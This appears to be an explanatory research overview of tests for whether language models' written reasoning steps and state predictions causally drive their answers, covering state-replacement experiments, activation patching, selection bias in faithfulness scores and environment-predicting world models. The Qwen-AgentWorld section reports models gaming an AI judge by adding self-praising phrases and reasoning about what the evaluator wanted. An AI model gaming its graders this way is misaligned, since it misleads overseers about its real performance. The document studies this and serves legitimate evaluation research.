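There are four common ways to test whether an answer depends on the states a model has written.

| Test | Result if the answer depends on the written states | Result if it doesn't | Another explanation for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the text short and ask for the answer | Accuracy falls, especially after an early cut | Accuracy stays the same | The model can track the remaining events in one forward pass |
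| Replace one written state with a wrong one | Later states and the answer follow from the wrong state | The model continues from the true state | The activations hold a second copy of the true state |
| Replace the states with filler of equal length | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays the same | The model uses the extra tokens to combine events in parallel |
| Ask for the answer at once | Accuracy falls | Accuracy stays the same | The model has two methods, and uses the written states when it has them |

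A fall in accuracy can also mislead, because unfamiliar filler or a text that stops abruptly might cause errors even in a model that didn't need the states. Replacing a state is the most informative of these tests because, as with a well-chosen activation patch, we can predict which wrong answer the model should give if it uses the replacement. If the model gives neither that answer nor the true one, the edit probably just disrupted it.

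The model also has to rewrite the later steps, since the old ones would still contain the original state. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step and lets the model regenerate everything after it. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) adds the reverse test, which replaces a wrong intermediate result with the right one. If the final answer then becomes correct, confusion is unlikely to explain the change.

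*LIFT* (2025) proposes a graded measure. If *q* is the question, *a* the model's original answer, **r** its reasoning text and **r**′ the text with one step changed, the step's influence is

log *p*(*a* | *q*, **r**) − log *p*(*a* | *q*, **r**′)

Editing a reasoning step and measuring how much less likely the original answer becomes can detect a small effect that leaves the most probable answer unchanged. However, this measurement alone can't distinguish a model that follows the new step from one that the edit confused, because either could make the original answer less likely.

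### What false states did to the trained network

Zhang and colleagues put false states into the text their network had written. The network still gave the next state almost perfectly when an earlier state was false, but its accuracy fell to 0.017 when the most recent state was false. The network therefore depends on the last written state and not on earlier ones, as we'd expect if it updates the state event by event.

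An accuracy of 0.017 is also about one in 60, which is what guessing would give. A network that updated faithfully from the false state would get the true next state wrong too, because in these tasks an event never takes two different states to the same next state. Accuracy alone therefore can't distinguish faithful updating from guessing. The neurons that respond to combinations of event and previous state are some evidence of faithful updating, but a more direct test would be to count how often the network gave the state that follows from the false one.

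The researchers then retrained the network on texts that contained false states, and its accuracy after a false state rose from 0.017 to 0.896. It had learned to use the activations one token further back, from which it had originally predicted the true state. When the researchers blocked access to those activations in the final layer, a probe could hardly find the correct next state any more. Doing the same in the original network made little difference.

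This complicates the replacement test. The retrained network still uses the previous state to compute the next one, but it takes that state from its activations, so it mostly ignores a false state in its text. A tester who saw only its outputs might conclude that it writes the states without using them. A large model that rereads the story and corrects the false state would also seem to ignore it.

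In another version of the experiment, the training texts left out some of the states. Probes then found the next three states in the activations at the last token. When the researchers suppressed the first of these, the second also became almost unreadable, and they concluded that the network was computing the skipped states in successive layers. A model that writes down only every third state may therefore be simulating partly in the text and partly within a forward pass.

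Writing out the states did not let the network handle series much longer than those it had trained on. After training on up to 20 events, it got 99 per cent of series right at 20 events, 53 per cent at 23, and none at 30. The depth limit can't explain this, because each step still requires just one update. The network may have trouble finding event 23 in the list. These were GPT-2 networks trained on artificial tasks, so the circuits may differ in models that learned to reason from ordinary text.

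### Replacing a step in the text or in the activations

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) tested two general models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B. Each problem gave facts about invented names, such as who mentors whom, and asked a question that required following two to six of those facts in sequence. The model wrote down the name it reached at each step. The facts don't change during a problem, so the test doesn't measure state tracking, but each step depends on the one before.

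The researchers replaced one name in the model's text with another, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. They chose new names for which the facts implied a different final answer. In a separate test, they left the text unchanged and patched in activations for the new name at the tokens of the old name.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved in the required format | 224 of 250 | 120 of 250 |
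| Predicted new answer after editing the text | 88.2% | 67.6% |
| Predicted new answer after patching activations | 76.9% | 54.8% |
| The same, for two-step problems | 75–79% at every length | 68.4% |
| The same, for six-step problems | 75–79% at every length | 29.7% |

For Qwen3-4B, patching the same activations in at random places produced the predicted answer only 11.3 per cent of the time. So both tests suggest that the larger model usually relies on what it has written. The smaller model relied on its written steps much less in long problems, where it seems to need them most.

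Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing the text overstates how much the written steps matter. But patching might instead understate it, because the original name was still in the text and the patch changed its activations at only one layer. Even when they patched the underlying fact in the prompt, the predicted answer appeared only 83 per cent of the time. The true figure for Qwen3-4B may therefore lie closer to 88 than to 77 per cent, at least on these simple problems.

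Both figures also leave out problems that the model originally got wrong. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, examined the effect of this choice. They changed a value in arithmetic problems and checked whether the model's answer changed to the exact recomputed result. Let *A* be 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't, and let *C* be 1 if the original answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Counting only problems with right answers raises the score by

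Cov(*A*, *C*) / *P*(*C* = 1)

For example, suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right and responds correctly to the edit in 72 of those, but in only 8 of the other 20. Its score is 80 per cent over all the problems and 90 per cent over those it got right. In tests of GLM-5.3 on 1,000 problems, the difference between these two scores was 7.4 percentage points. Less than half of that difference arose because problems with more operations are harder. Qwen3-1.7B solved fewer than half of its problems in the required format, so its score of 54.8 per cent could be too high for the same reason.

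### Models trained to predict an environment

Some developers now train models specifically to predict what an environment will do next. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, call these text world models. Given a state and an action, the model describes the result, such as the output of a command or the next page of a website. The survey distinguishes these models from systems in which a language model writes a simulation program that a computer then runs. The program in such a system clearly updates a state, but that is not evidence of how the language model works.

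*CWM* (2025) describes Meta's Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters. Its training data include more than 120 million Python functions, with the values of their variables recorded after each line runs. If a program sets *x* to 3, then *y* to *x* + 4, then *x* to 2*y*, the model should write that *x* is 3, then *y* is 7, then *x* is 14. It should write an ellipsis for any variable that hasn't changed.

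This format makes the states easy to check, because a real Python interpreter gives the correct value after every line. It also encourages retrieval, since the model can find the current value of *x* by looking back for the last line that states it. That rule was a shortcut in the box stories, but here it is part of a correct procedure, as long as the model wrote the earlier values correctly.

In the Meta team's tests on smaller models with 8 billion parameters, adding the execution records raised the score on CruxEval-O, a test of predicting what short functions return, from 44.6 to 73.9 per cent. But this improvement didn't help models of that size fix real software bugs, as their scores on SWE-bench Verified were almost the same, at 18.6 and 18.4 per cent.

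A correct return value doesn't show that a model went through the program line by line. Some of the training data describe a program's execution in ordinary language and skip repetitive parts such as loops. The team also hopes to build a "neural debugger" that can jump to a later line in constant time, which would mean predicting a state without writing the earlier ones. A simple test would be to change *y* from 7 to 8 in the written record and see whether the model then writes that *x* is 16, as it should if it uses the record.

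### How Qwen-AgentWorld's predictions are scored

The models in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, from June 2026, predict the responses of seven kinds of environment, including computer terminals, search engines and Android phones. They write reasoning text before each prediction. The Qwen team tested them on 2,170 steps from real sessions in which other models used such environments.

Another language model, GPT-5.2, scored each prediction against the real response for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. The contents of a file had to match exactly, but a process number only had to be plausible. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model averaged 58.71 out of 100, compared with 58.25 for GPT-5.4 and 54.74 for the model it was built from. These scores are not the percentage of predictions that were correct.

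A model can also earn higher marks without predicting better. During training, the models learned to add phrases praising their own output, which raised their marks until the team introduced countermeasures. In another experiment, training only on terminals also improved predictions about search, software and other tools. The team takes this as evidence of general knowledge about how environments behave, which may be right. But the improvements appeared within the first ten training steps, so the model may partly have learned what the judge rewards.

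Each test question also includes the real history of the session, so a model can find the current folder by looking for the last command that changed it, and an error in one prediction doesn't carry over to the next. Li, Wang and colleagues report single-step accuracy of about 99 per cent in some structured text environments. At that rate, a model that had to continue from its own predictions would get through 50 steps without an error only about 61 per cent of the time.

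The reasoning text often looks like simulation. In one example, the model works out what happens when a command requests a page from a local server. Node.js is missing, so the server never started and nothing is listening on the port. The request fails silently, so the next program receives empty input and reports a particular error. The 129 samples of reasoning contain 1,347 uses of "Wait!", where the model stopped to re-examine a prediction. But some of the reasoning was about other things, such as what the evaluator wanted or how to avoid revealing the answer to a search task.

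The team also trained an agent to predict environments and then examined its reasoning text as it worked in a terminal. When the reasoning included a prediction about the next response, the prediction was right 78.3 per cent of the time, up from 69.9 per cent before the training. The agent's success rate on the tasks rose from 33 to 40 per cent. The training could have improved both separately, although the team calls these gains direct evidence that better predictions raised the success rate. Researchers could test that claim by replacing a correct prediction in the reasoning text with a wrong one and checking whether the agent chooses a different action.

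### Agents with a perfect simulator

A model may not use accurate predictions well even when it has access to them. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let nine models try an action in a simulator before taking it. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, pushing boxes to their targets, and controlling a robot arm. For these tasks the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right.

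Access to the simulator lowered the average success rate of six models, left one unchanged and slightly raised two. GPT-5 used it in 21 per cent of tasks, and its success rate rose from 47 to 48 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick used it in almost every task, and its success rate fell from 35 to 27 per cent. Requiring the models to simulate before acting lowered performance further. The models often repeated simulations without making progress, or misread the results. Models that called the simulator more often succeeded less, though they may have called it more because the tasks were harder.

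Qian and colleagues conclude that agents mainly struggle to decide what to simulate, interpret the result and act on it. They didn't test Claude or Gemini, and newer models may do better. Calling an outside tool also differs from using an internal model. Still, the simulator's transition rule was exact, so a wrong rule can't explain these failures. An agent that plans badly might therefore have an accurate internal simulator and fail to use it, so testers need to ask the agent directly what each action would lead to.
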